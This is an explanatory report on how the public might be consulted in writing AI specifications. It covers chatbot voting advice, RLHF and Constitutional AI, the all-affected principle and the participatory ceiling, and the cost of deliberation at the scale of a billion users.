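# Consulting the People Affected by AI Systems: Methods, Costs and Limits of Scale

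## What it means to involve the public in specifying an AI system

The specification of an AI system is the written rules, examples or preference data that set out how the system should behave. The company that builds the system usually writes the specification, which affects many people besides the company's customers. Many researchers, firms and governments now think the people affected should have a say in it. Others think consulting them costs too much or has the wrong goal.

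Whom to vote for is a good test case for chatbots, and American voters asked them that question in the autumn of 2026. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). When he raised politics once before, ChatGPT refused. This time it offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose, but declined to tell him how to vote. In a September survey that NPR cites, about one in five voters said they consulted chatbots for election news and voting.

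The company has to choose between those behaviours. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) sorts the leading providers' options into four: work facts from a trusted source into the answer, give neutral information, send the user elsewhere, or refuse. Whichever the company chooses will also affect people who never open the app, since Johnson's neighbours get the same senator as he does. A candidate with little public record gets little detail in the comparison, as happened to one of the two Senate candidates when Johnson asked about immigration.

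Outsiders can easily miss modest shifts in an AI system's behaviour. Just before the vote, Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races ask the same questions from their own accounts. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that 2 of 576 voting-advice answers contained an outright recommendation. About a week after the election, the researchers repeated the exercise with 167 users, who asked whom they should have voted for. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of the candidates it named were Democrats (CITP Blog, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have*, 2026). The results are preliminary, and the researchers cannot tell whether the difference arose because the election was over or because the question was in the past tense. Neither the candidates nor Johnson's neighbours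 had any obvious way to influence when ChatGPT would decline to recommend a candidate.

### The forms a specification takes

A rule about voting advice can exist as preference data without anyone writing it down. The data records which of two answers a person ranked higher, and the model learns the rule from thousands of these choices during training.

It can also exist as written principles. The best-known example is the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. Short worked examples show which answers are acceptable. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one, and an answer that opens with ethical questions counts as a violation. On politics, the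 section headed "Assume an objective point of view" calls for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The company also collects feedback from the public and credits it with many revisions.

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, lists comparable rules for political topics in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025): no unsolicited political opinions, neutral terms where possible, and the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks for it. But its main document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), generally favors good judgment over strict rules because rules fail to anticipate every situation, though it acknowledges that rules are more predictable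 and make violations easier to spot. This trade-off matters for public involvement because someone new to the field can form a view on "never name a candidate" in a minute or two, but will find it much harder to say yes or no to "use good judgment about elections".

Rules for a single application are the narrowest form of specification. A newspaper or county election office that builds a service on someone else's model adds its own instructions, which the model receives before each conversation. These instructions can differ greatly from the developer's defaults. Anthropic lets business customers configure Claude to reflect their own values if they follow its usage policy, and OpenAI lets developers steer even the model's point of view within safety limits. So even if the public decided the general rule on political answers, individual products built on the model could still follow different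 rules.

### How a specification becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people comparing two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one. A second model, called a reward model, then learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is usually modelled as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is an answer's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot, over many rounds, towards answers that score highly. The views that enter this process are those of whoever does the rating. Suppose six raters in ten like an answer that declines to name a candidate and four want a name. The declining answer gets the higher score, and a chatbot trained hard enough on that score will decline nearly every time,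 so users will rarely see the kind of answer the other four preferred.

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model does much of the comparing, guided by a constitution, which is a specification written as plain-language principles. In the original recipe, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. The developer trains a reward model on these picks, as it would on human choices. Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, in part because Claude struggled to apply the guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Azar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI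 Constitution* that the new text still enters training through synthetic data (text generated by models) and the ranking of responses. Outsiders can read and amend a page of principles, which made it possible to run Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in drafting a constitution from public input.

Neither method guarantees the behaviour that the specification describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The Princeton audit found, for example, that when ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was switched on, its answers moved about a tenth of a standard deviation towards the user's own party. Two AI judges rated the answers. The lean seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since they so rarely gave open advice. The effect is slight, but a member of the public who had voted for objectivity would probably not have had it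 in mind.

### Participatory design, from the workplace to AI

The idea that people should help design the machines they live with is much older than chatbots. In the late 1970s, researchers and Scandinavian trade unions began joint projects because they worried that computers would replace skilled workers or make their jobs less skilled. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes the principles that emerged. Workers had a democratic right to shape their tools. Designers should learn the work, and workers should learn what the technology could do. Computers should be tools that skilled workers control, whereas the dominant view treated them as systems that constrained what people did. One strand of this work, the Collective Resource Approach, aimed to strengthen unions in bargaining with employers over new technology (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022, *Power to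 the People?*).

Large American corporations took up participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 80s, adopting the method more readily than its politics. They wanted to improve their products and save time and money, and the users who took part gained little beyond a better product. Both the commercial and the political motives survive. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) calls the first instrumental, meaning that participation gives better results, and the second normative, meaning that including the people a system affects is right in itself. An exercise with an instrumental aim fails if it doesn't improve the product, whereas one with a normative aim can fail even if it does.

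AI research largely missed these earlier waves. It began to need non-experts when it adopted methods that learn from large amounts of data. The team behind ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million labelled images, hired more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to filter and check the images. Those workers participated in AI in a loose sense, but Birhane and colleagues warn against confusing such labour with participation. They seem right, since the workers carried out a task that others had defined.

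A general chatbot also lacks most of what made the Scandinavian projects workable: a known workforce, a union to speak for it and an employer to negotiate with. Elmqvist and colleagues accept this. In their view, no community process can realistically match the capital and scale involved in training a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which developers build many different applications. They therefore work mainly on systems built on top of such models, where a school or a farm can still gather its people to take part.

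### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies often describe wider involvement as "democratising AI". Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguish at least four meanings of this phrase in *Democratising AI*.

- Democratising use means making AI easy for many people to obtain and operate. Stability AI promoted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in these terms.
- Democratising development means helping a wider range of people to design and build AI. More than 1,000 volunteers worked for a year on BLOOM, a language model that functions in 46 languages.
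- Democratising profits means spreading the money. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, an AI firm would bind itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits once they passed, for example, 1% of the world's economic output.
- Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared.

These aims can conflict. If the public wants to restrict access to a dangerous model, democratic governance requires restrictions that limit open development. Seger and colleagues therefore put governance first, arguing that wide use or open development is desirable only if the people who bear the consequences want it. The argument is good, but much of the difficulty then lies in deciding who those people are.

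Specifying an AI system involves both governance and development. Deciding what a chatbot may say about candidates is governance, while drafting the principles and rating the answers is development. A person can do either without the other. Raters who follow a company's instructions help develop the system but don't govern it. A citizens' panel governs when it sets a rule and leaves engineers to implement it. Who uses the system and who profits from it are largely irrelevant here. For example, a free account lets someone use ChatGPT but gives them no say in what it tells other people.

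### Degrees of participation

People can be consulted about a decision without having any power over it. Sherry Arnstein's classic 1969 article, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on American urban and anti-poverty programmes to describe eight rungs of increasing citizen power. She did not count the lowest two (manipulation and therapy) as participation, because officials use them to win people over or to "cure" them of their objections. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may hear and be heard but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give citizens real power over the decision. In a passage that Birhane and colleagues quote, Arnstein argued that "participation without redistribution of power" lets the powerful claim that they considered all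 sides while only some sides benefit. Critics of "participation-washing" now make the same complaint about decisions presented as shared when participants had little or no influence on them.

Delgado and colleagues adapt this line of thought to AI and distinguish four modes.

In **consultation**, people state preferences and someone else decides what to do with them. Examples include OpenAI's collective alignment, which gathers public views on model behaviour, and most of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined.

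In **inclusion**, people deliberate about options that others have drawn up. Citizens' juries on AI, small groups that hear evidence and discuss it before reaching a view, typically take this form. A jury that weighed the four ways of handling election questions would be an example if the company had chosen those four beforehand.

**Collaboration** begins when participants help create the options. Elmqvist and colleagues point to a project in which Tseng and colleagues worked with journalists to design a language model under journalists' control. The project revealed a conflict between one-size-fits-all foundation models and the way journalists work.

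Under **ownership**, participants shape the process as well as the outcome. Masakhane, a network of over 400 people from more than 20 countries, built machine translation for African languages this way. Its members voted on public meeting agendas, defined the research process together, and moved freely between roles, from speaking a language to building the models. They produced 46 benchmarks (standard tests of translation quality), covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. Birhane and colleagues observe that commercial firms could still take the data and tools and give nothing back. Māori speakers in New Zealand, who recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, dealt with that risk by refusing to share the recordings with companies.

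Arnstein's ladder implies that more participation is better. Delgado and colleagues offer their modes as a description and don't claim that every project should end in ownership. Birhane and colleagues argue that an exercise convened by a private company cannot stand in for democratic politics, where citizens hold rights and decision-makers answer to them. On that view, a legislature might be the right body to decide whether chatbots may give voting advice. If so, a company would be wrong to hand the decision to a panel it chose itself, even though doing so would move it up Arnstein's ladder.

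### How literally to take "everyone affected"

Read literally, "everyone affected" by the answer to Johnson's question includes West Virginians who own no computer. It also includes the rest of the country, because a senator votes on federal law, as well as foreigners affected by American trade policy, and children. One researcher on a social-welfare project told Delgado and colleagues that children were stakeholders in the system but had no agency in it, since the law does not regard them as capable of making decisions.

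An open invitation does not solve this. Birhane and colleagues write that "it is never everyone", and the people missing are typically the worst-off: those who read poorly, have no time to look for such opportunities or lack the right connections. A developer can instead try to write rules that protect absent people. Askell and colleagues distinguish Claude's "principals", whose instructions it should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should give weight to. Johnson's neighbour is at best a third party. Her interests may count for something in the answer, but Anthropic, rather than the neighbour, has decided how they count.

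A school that adapts an AI tool for its own pupils and teachers can involve nearly all of them in specifying it. This isn't possible for a model that answers voters across a whole country, so the people who write its specification have to decide whom they can accept leaving out and who may speak for those people.

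## Setting the question and working out who is affected

Organisers can't list the people affected by an AI system until they have set the question, because the list depends on what is still undecided. Suppose a hospital is buying a triage tool, software that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. If the only open question is how the screen should show the ranking, the people affected are mostly nurses. If the hospital is still deciding how heavily the tool should weigh chest pain, everyone in the waiting room has an interest, because moving one patient up the queue moves others down. If the tool may also send people home, the list also includes the family doctors who will see them next and the relatives who will look after them overnight.

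The question also depends on who is consulted. Managers and the vendor will probably ask how to configure the tool. Patients and nurses might ask whether the department needs it at all, or whether the money would be better spent on two extra nurses. That option gives a stake to people who had none before, such as the nurses the hospital might hire. A hospital can therefore draft a question, list the people it affects, ask a few of them whether it is the right question, and then revise both the question and the list.

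The developer of a general chatbot faces the same circular problem. If the company has already decided to give neutral information about elections and is only choosing the wording, a Senate candidate has little at stake. If it is also considering letting the chatbot name a preferred candidate, anyone running for the Senate seat has a great deal at stake, and so does everyone the winner would represent.

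### The all-affected principle and the boundary problem

The usual starting point for deciding whom to include is the all-affected principle, the claim that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024) trace it in *The All-Affected Principle* to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches all must have the approval of all. The modern version comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions "should have the right to participate in that government".

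Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed problems with it. Residents of the same city may have very different stakes in its schools and its planning rules, so the principle might give someone a vote on one but not the other. People who pay more tax might claim more say. A friend in Latin America had told Dahl, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much, and Dahl saw some wisdom in this.

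His version covers only governments. Most contributors to the collection that Fung and Gray introduce extend the principle to companies and charities, and some extend it to individuals. An AI company might object that it isn't a government and that people who dislike its chatbot can stop using it, but people who are affected by the chatbot without using it don't have that option.

Dahl also complained that the great philosophers of democracy had barely asked how to decide who "the people" are. Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983 and argued that democratic theory cannot solve it. Arrhenius's *The boundary problem in democratic theory* quotes Whelan's argument that democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so it cannot settle "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group". A vote on who should vote would need its own electorate, which someone would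 also have to choose. Arrhenius gives the example of Ireland, where a Unionist and a nationalist could both be dedicated democrats and still disagree about where the border should run, which can determine who is in the majority.

Companies that consult the public usually decide whom to include before the consultation begins. When Anthropic gathered public input for Collective Constitutional AI, it asked about 1,000 adults, all in the United States. Their votes could not have settled whether Canadians should have been included.

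### Goodin's argument that almost everyone counts

In a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests*, the philosopher Robert Goodin began with the natural reading of the principle, that the people a decision actually affects should make it. But whom it affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. So no one could know who was entitled to vote until the vote was over. In the hospital, relatives would have a claim to be heard about sending patients home only if the hospital later sent them home.

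Goodin therefore argued that anyone whom any of the options might affect should have a say, whichever option wins. But whoever writes the agenda could then shrink the electorate by leaving options off it, so Goodin also counted people whom the omitted options might affect. Most organisations could in theory decide to do a great many things, so this group includes nearly everyone in the world. Goodin accepted this conclusion and, as Fung and Gray summarise his view, would give every person on earth a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

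*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but treats the result as a reason to doubt the principle. Theorists wanted the principle to show where to draw the boundaries of a democratic group, and a principle that includes everyone cannot do that.

For a single hospital, the argument is somewhat theoretical. No sensible manager would consult the whole region about the layout of a screen, even though the hospital could have spent the money on a scanner that anyone in the region might have needed. Goodin's conclusion is much closer to literally true for a foundation model. Developers release such models so that other people can find uses for them, including uses the developers never listed, and nobody can rule out in advance that one of those uses will affect a given person.

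### Suitors, stakes and subjects

Robert Nozick's objection, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), doesn't depend on remote possibilities. In his example, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will matter a great deal to all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries, because the decision is hers by right.

This helps an AI company only to the extent that its control of a model resembles her control of her own life. The comparison has some merit, since churches, universities and corporations can legitimately govern themselves without being directly democratic, as Anna Stilz, a critic of the principle, observes in a chapter that Fung and Gray summarise. A company can surely choose its chatbot's name and sense of humour without asking anyone. But its handling of election questions is much harder to see as a private matter, because so many voters now ask chatbots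 about elections.

One repair gives people a say in proportion to their stake. Fung and Gray's example is a school's parent-teacher association, which admits parents and teachers but not the rest of the neighbourhood. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss several ways to set the weights. Under what they call the Independent Proportionality Criterion, the more a decision affects a person compared with others, the more their vote on it counts, regardless of their power over other decisions. The Equal Quantum Criterion, which comes from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions. A nurse could use most of hers on decisions about triage and have little left for decisions about chatbots.

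Proportional weights shrink Goodin's worldwide electorate to a manageable size in practice, because someone with a tiny chance of a small effect gets almost no weight. They don't protect the woman with four suitors. If her stake is 10 and each suitor's is 4, they outvote her by 16 to 10. The same can happen with a chatbot. If a rule affects 10,000 translators with a stake of 10 each and a billion users with a stake of 0.001 each, the translators hold 100,000 votes and the users a million, so a trivial convenience for the users outweighs the translators' livelihoods. Someone must also measure the stakes, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own. The equal-quantum version avoids the measuring because people show what matters to them by how they divide their votes among decisions, but it works only if they know which decisions are coming.

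The other repair gives a say only to people who are subject to the rules. This all-subjected principle has roots in Locke and Rousseau, who asked what could justify a government's power to command. It gives the suitors in Nozick's example no say in the woman's choice, since they don't have to obey her. It also excludes Dahl's friend in Latin America, who lives under other laws. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, set out the most credible account they can find of what being subject to the law means. They conclude that even this account has serious difficulties, and that the principle works best as part of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it anyway.

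The narrower test gives odd results when applied to AI. Patients are fairly clearly subject to a triage tool, because its ranking helps determine how long they wait. Chatbot users probably qualify too, because they accept the company's terms. But a candidate whom a chatbot describes badly has not accepted any terms and has no rules to obey. The test would therefore leave out the people who are hardest to notice from inside the company.

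Other critics doubt that deciding who takes part should come first. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that democracy is about what people do as agents, and that attention should therefore shift from who makes a decision to the limits on what a group may do. Joseph Carens similarly argues that the most important question about immigration is what the policy should be, and that human rights constrain the answer whoever votes. For a chatbot, a rule against falsely accusing a private person of a crime should hold whether or not that person sat on a panel. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021) goes further and rejects three common reasons for giving affected people a right to take part: protecting interests, self-government and welfare.

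These objections are strongest against treating the principle as a formula for allocating votes. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use, as a "democratic tripwire". When a decision damages someone's important interests and that person has no way to influence it, someone should check whether something is wrong. The remedy might be a vote, but it might also be a chance to speak, a union, or a duty on the decision-maker to review the effects on people who are absent. A developer can use the tripwire without settling the philosophical debate, but still needs a list of people to check.

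### Two lists of affected people

A list of affected people for the hospital and one for a general chatbot can use the same headings, but the groups under those headings differ greatly in size.

| | Hospital triage tool | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Nurses and doctors in the emergency department | Anyone with an account, and businesses that build products on the model |
| People it describes or judges | Patients in the queue | Election candidates, job applicants whom an employer screens with it, anyone a user asks about |
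| People whose work trained it | Nurses whose past rankings served as examples, and past patients whose records did | Writers, programmers, people who post in online forums, paid raters |
| People who compete with it, or with its users, for work | Nurses whose shifts the hospital might cut | Translators and illustrators, and applicants whose rivals use it to write their letters |

The hospital could name most of the people in its column from staff rotas and patient records. A chatbot company knows its account holders and business customers but has only a vague idea who belongs in the other three rows.

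Most of those people are secondary stakeholders, the term Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) use in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* for people who influence AI systems and are influenced by them but have no direct contract with any system. Ajmani and colleagues mention the Hollywood writers who went on strike partly over AI, and the moderators who made some 8,000 of Reddit's forums private. They describe the Reddit protest as a reaction to the company's new data dealings with AI firms, although many moderators were also angry about charges that threatened the apps they relied on. In both cases, the people affected came forward without any company having first listed them.

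Once affected people have been identified, they still need a way to take part. Ajmani and colleagues describe meaningful participation as a ladder on which people must first be informed, then be able to consent or refuse, and only then gain agency. People who wrote forum posts ten years ago usually miss the first step, because nobody told them that the posts would train a model. Ajmani and colleagues argue that broad terms of service, often the only mechanism on offer, don't amount to informed consent. Their evidence comes from interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, recruited through researchers' online groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums. All 12 already knew that they had a connection to AI. A study that recruits this way can show how frustrating the connection is, but it cannot reach people who don't know they have one.

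The definition also leaves out some of the people in the table's bottom row. A translator who has lost work to a chatbot, but whose translations never entered its training data, has no influence on the system and so isn't a secondary stakeholder in the strict sense. Value-Sensitive Design, an older design method, has a broader term, indirect stakeholders, for people whom a system can affect although they never interact with it. That term covers the translator, but it also covers nearly everyone else. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in a system that faces the general public.

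People whose work helped to train a model may have a claim to a say even if the model doesn't affect them. Laura Valentini, another contributor to the collection, lived in Britain as a non-citizen during the Brexit referendum and couldn't vote. She thinks she was owed some influence because people who help to sustain a country's shared arrangements, as she did, should have a say in changing them, and not because of the effect on her. By the same logic, a novelist whose books helped to train a model could claim a say in how the developer collects and uses such work, even if the model didn't reduce her sales. It isn't obvious that her claim would extend to the chatbot's answers about elections.

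A project can have serious indirect effects on people its planners did not consider. Fung and Gray recount a case from the chapter by Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich on philanthropy. The Gates Foundation put about $100 million into treating AIDS in Botswana, and deaths from AIDS fell significantly. Over the same period, infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics say the foundation's higher pay drew doctors and nurses away from ordinary care. If they are right, a consultation with AIDS patients would have missed the mothers and infants. A hospital that consults only emergency patients about a triage tool could make the same mistake if running the tool takes staff from another ward.

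### The participatory ceiling

The hospital's list is long but finite, and someone could invite many of the people on it. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that nothing comparable is possible for the underlying model. They reviewed existing attempts to involve outsiders in foundation models and sorted them using the four modes of participation from Delgado and colleagues. They classed rating pairs of answers as consultation in every respect. Projects in which the public helps to write rules did somewhat better on who took part and why, but participants still had no assurance that their input would change the model and no say over whether or where it should be used. Red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, left developers to decide what to do about the findings. Suresh and colleagues conclude that communities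 cannot meaningfully shape a model meant for almost every use, a limit they call the participatory ceiling.

They give two causes. One is that a few well-funded companies own most of these models and answer chiefly to shareholders. These companies have stressed that they aren't liable for what individual users do with their products, which weakens their incentive to work with the people harmed. Partnering with an advocacy group also lets outsiders see more to criticise.

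The other cause is the model's generality, which would remain even if a university, a government or an open-source community built it. Participation has traditionally relied on what people know about their own surroundings. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high-school teacher who is asked whether it is more important for a language model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. She could say far more about the risks of a particular tutoring tool in her own classroom. When she comments on the general model, she is also competing with a vast number of other people for one developer's attention.

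The review interprets selected projects and doesn't measure how much influence participants had. Its standard is also high, since Suresh and colleagues count participation as meaningful when it shifts decision-making power to people who have less of it. A company that only wants a better product might be satisfied with much less influence for participants. The argument from generality is weaker than it looks in at least one way, because a developer doesn't have to ask people about respect in the abstract. It can show them an actual question about an election and several possible answers, and most adults could say which they prefer. But the developer cannot easily show them every kind of question, or promise that the model will generalise from their choices as they would wish.

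Suresh and colleagues propose moving most of the participation to a layer between the general model, which they call the "foundation", and the particular application, which they call the "surface". This middle layer, the "subfloor", serves one domain, such as health care or journalism, and includes shared data, specially trained models, audits and rules. Charities, local governments or unions would own it. Focusing on one domain makes it clearer whom to invite, and the results of their participation carry over to every application built on that layer.

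Their example from clinical care is hypothetical, although they discussed it with an expert in the field. Software listens to a conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and drafts a note for the medical record. It has to handle many accents and dialects, and a misheard word could end up in the record. The developer of the general model is too removed from clinical work to know which mistakes matter there. A single clinic's staff would know, but the clinic may have too few recordings of a less common dialect to test the software properly. If each clinic did its own testing, hundreds would also be repeating the same work.

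At the domain layer, patient organisations work together. One in a mainly Black community collects recordings of African American Language and identifies Black maternal health as a major area of risk. Black midwives help decide what to record and which harms to look for. Another organisation, representing Asian-American immigrants, records the accents and idioms of its community and identifies mental health as a risk area. Engineers use the combined recordings to train a shared speech model, and auditors keep checking it for both sets of risks.

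The decision then passes to an individual hospital, where patients and staff review the audits and decide whether they want the software at all. Suresh and colleagues consider it very important that they can refuse it at this layer. If they accept it, they can test it on local patients, let people opt out of having it listen, and require that doctor and patient be able to check each summary before it enters the record.

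Consultation on a triage tool could work the same way. Patient organisations and emergency nurses from many hospitals could agree on which mistakes are intolerable, such as missing a heart attack in a woman with unusual symptoms. Each hospital could then consult its own patients and decide whether the tool may send people home. Patients can answer that question, and the hospital wouldn't need to collect national data on heart attacks first.

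Suresh and colleagues discuss several drawbacks of this arrangement. With three layers, it is harder to say who should answer for a mistake. A domain body with a very large remit, such as representing the English language, could become as remote as the company it was supposed to balance. Much of the work of collecting and managing data would fall on people who already have less time and money than most. The boundary problem also returns, since somebody has to decide where one domain ends and which organisations may speak within it.

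Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, are more hopeful about scale. They find three tensions between commercial AI and community participation. Companies centralise development, while communities spread it out. Companies work with publics they can calculate, whereas participatory projects often work with publics that identify themselves. Companies tend to value public input for its results, while communities value it for its own sake. They consider these tensions contingent rather than irresolvable, arguing that commercial AI grew through heavy investment in infrastructure and that participation would need dedicated infrastructure too. Their argument fits the part of the ceiling that comes from corporate control, which laws and money could change. It applies less to the part that comes from generality, because more infrastructure can bring more teachers into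 the process, but each would still be one voice among a great many on a model meant for everything.

### What only the foundation layer can settle

Some rules cannot be left to the hospital or newsroom that uses a model, and rules about training data are the clearest case. Once a developer has trained a model on a novelist's books, a business that builds on the model cannot remove them. Suresh and colleagues mention a partial solution called SILO, which keeps sensitive or copyrighted text in a separate store. The model draws on this store when answering but never trains on it, so authors can withdraw their work. Only the developer of the underlying model can adopt such a design.

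Absolute prohibitions also belong at the foundation layer. If every application developer could decide whether to allow help with a biological weapon, the most permissive one would in effect decide for all. The rules about how far a business may change the model's behaviour belong there too. A patient organisation cannot permit something that the model's developer has forbidden, so the foundation layer also determines how much is left for the other layers to decide.

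The three layers fit a general chatbot awkwardly. When Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter, asked ChatGPT about his ballot, he was using the model maker's own application, with no domain body or local institution between him and OpenAI. Election officials, voters' groups and the parties might form such a body and agree on rules for voting advice, which several companies might adopt for their chatbots. This would be the kind of domain layer Suresh and colleagues want, with a question narrow enough for participants to answer. But the companies would have to accept the rules, which would not cover the same chatbot's answers about divorce, tax, grief and homework.

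Writers and journalists show how people in one field can put pressure on the developers of foundation models. An individual writer has little leverage over a developer that has already used her work. In another of Suresh and colleagues' case studies, publishers and creators act together, perhaps through the NewsGuild, a union for media workers, to demand that developers remove or filter their work from existing datasets. They then offer a licensed collection that developers must pay to use. This group has more leverage because publishers own work that developers want and journalists have a union that could represent them.

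Many people affected by AI systems, such as a man whom a chatbot confuses with a criminal, have no guild to bargain for them. Thomas Christiano points out in his chapter in Fung and Gray's collection that the side with more at stake in a bargain often has less power, because it has worse alternatives if the talks fail. For example, a translator with no other trade needs an agreement far more than the developer does. Advocacy groups can speak for some of the people affected, but those people rarely chose them. Companies that say what absent third parties would want don't have those people's authorisation either.

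In the case of the biological weapon, everyone alive is affected, as Goodin's argument implies. Only governments regularly claim to speak for whole populations, and each speaks for its own. Melissa Williams, also in the collection, adds that the all-affected principle can be used to test whether existing power is legitimate but doesn't explain how people could build an institution able to make binding decisions. No such institution covers everyone a foundation model affects. A developer that wants to hear from them has to consult individuals in many countries and languages, which requires funding.

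## What it would cost to ask everyone

Robert Dahl, who gave the all-affected principle its modern form, also calculated how long it would take to hear everyone. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) imagined a village assembly of 100 adults who each speak for ten minutes, which would take two eight-hour days. In a town of 10,000, it would take 208 days, or almost two years if each person spoke for half an hour.

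Dahl warned against reading these figures too literally, because most people at a meeting don't speak. He cited a study of more than 1,100 town meetings in Vermont between 1970 and 1994. On average, 139 people were present at the fullest point of each meeting, and 45, or 7% of the town's eligible voters, spoke for about five minutes each. Dahl thought probably far fewer than 100 people could speak in any meeting. The speakers in effect represent the people who stay silent, although nothing ensures that they are typical.

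Elected representatives also have too little time to consult everyone individually. A member of the US House of Representatives who gave ten minutes to each of 400,000 constituents would need more than twenty years of eight-hour days.

### Ten minutes each for 1.2 billion people

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If they spoke one after another for ten minutes each, day and night, it would take about 22,800 years. An online survey would let them all answer at once, but ten minutes each would still add up to 200 million hours. An eight-hour deliberation with all of them would take 9.6 billion hours of their time, roughly what five million full-time employees work in a year.

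France's citizens' convention on the climate, which began in 2019, paid its members €10.03 an hour for lost earnings if they attended during working hours. Sitzenstuhl, a French member of parliament, obtained this rate from his government in 2023 (*Coût de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*). The table applies it to all users and to a sample of 1,000.

| | 1,000 people | 1.2 billion people |
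|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes each | 167 hours, about €1,700 | 200 million hours, about €2 billion |
| Eight hours each | 8,000 hours, about €80,000 | 9.6 billion hours, about €96 billion |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real project. A French rate is too high for many of the countries where users live. The totals leave out affected people who don't use the product, as well as every cost except participants' time. Whatever the rate, asking all the users takes 1.2 million times as many hours as asking the sample.

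Vlahos, in *Why Millions Can Deliberate*, argues that mass deliberation is limited by how societies organise time rather than by the number of people. He says societies treat democracy as something to do after work and participation as a luxury. He has a point, since Dahl's table doesn't show that people would refuse to take part if they had paid time off. But somebody would have to pay for that time, and people still couldn't use those hours for other work.

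Speaking in parallel also makes it harder for people to hear one another. If the 1.2 billion users met in groups of ten, each would hear only nine other people, and someone would have to combine the results from 120 million groups. *Why Millions Can Deliberate* points to ancient Athens, where deliberation and decisions moved between bodies that each drew on many citizens, and calls for mass deliberation alongside small panels. Such a system could spread the work more widely, but people would have to carry arguments from one body to another.

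### Which costs grow with numbers

Participants' pay is a small part of what a serious deliberation costs. The French climate convention brought together 150 people, chosen by lot, to propose ways to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions. The government put the total cost at €5,974,675, or almost €40,000 per member. The amounts in the table come from the government's reply to Sitzenstuhl, and the last column is a judgment about what would happen if more people took part.

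| Item | Cost | If more people take part |
|---|---|---|
| Running the discussions | €2,091,582 | Rises with the number of groups |
| Set-up, cleaning, insurance and other logistics | €852,702 | Rises in steps, as the venue fills up |
| Short-term contracts and staff allowances | €837,815 | Rises, but more slowly than the number of people |
| Travel, food and lodging | €814,288 | Rises with each person who attends |
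| Communication | €499,672 | Mostly fixed |
| Payments to members | €489,220 | Rises with each person |
| Choosing members by lot | €282,423 | Rises with each place, unless everyone is invited |

The listed items add up to about €107,000 less than the stated total. They also understate staff time, because about 50 employees of the host institution worked on the convention, with an average of 25 there each weekend.

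Recruitment is expensive because most people who receive an invitation never take part. According to Involve's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat*, a polling company drew 255,000 phone numbers at random to fill the convention's 150 places, or 1,700 per place. (*Can Deliberative Participatory Fora Cure Representation Gaps in France and Germany?* says the organisers contacted about 225,000 people.) Česnulaitytė reports in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* that Canadian and Australian organisers typically send 10,000 to 20,000 letters to fill a panel of around 40. An organiser who invites everyone saves the cost of the lottery but still has to persuade reluctant people to answer. A chatbot company can show a question to all its users for almost nothing, but it would reach few of the people who are affected without using the chatbot.

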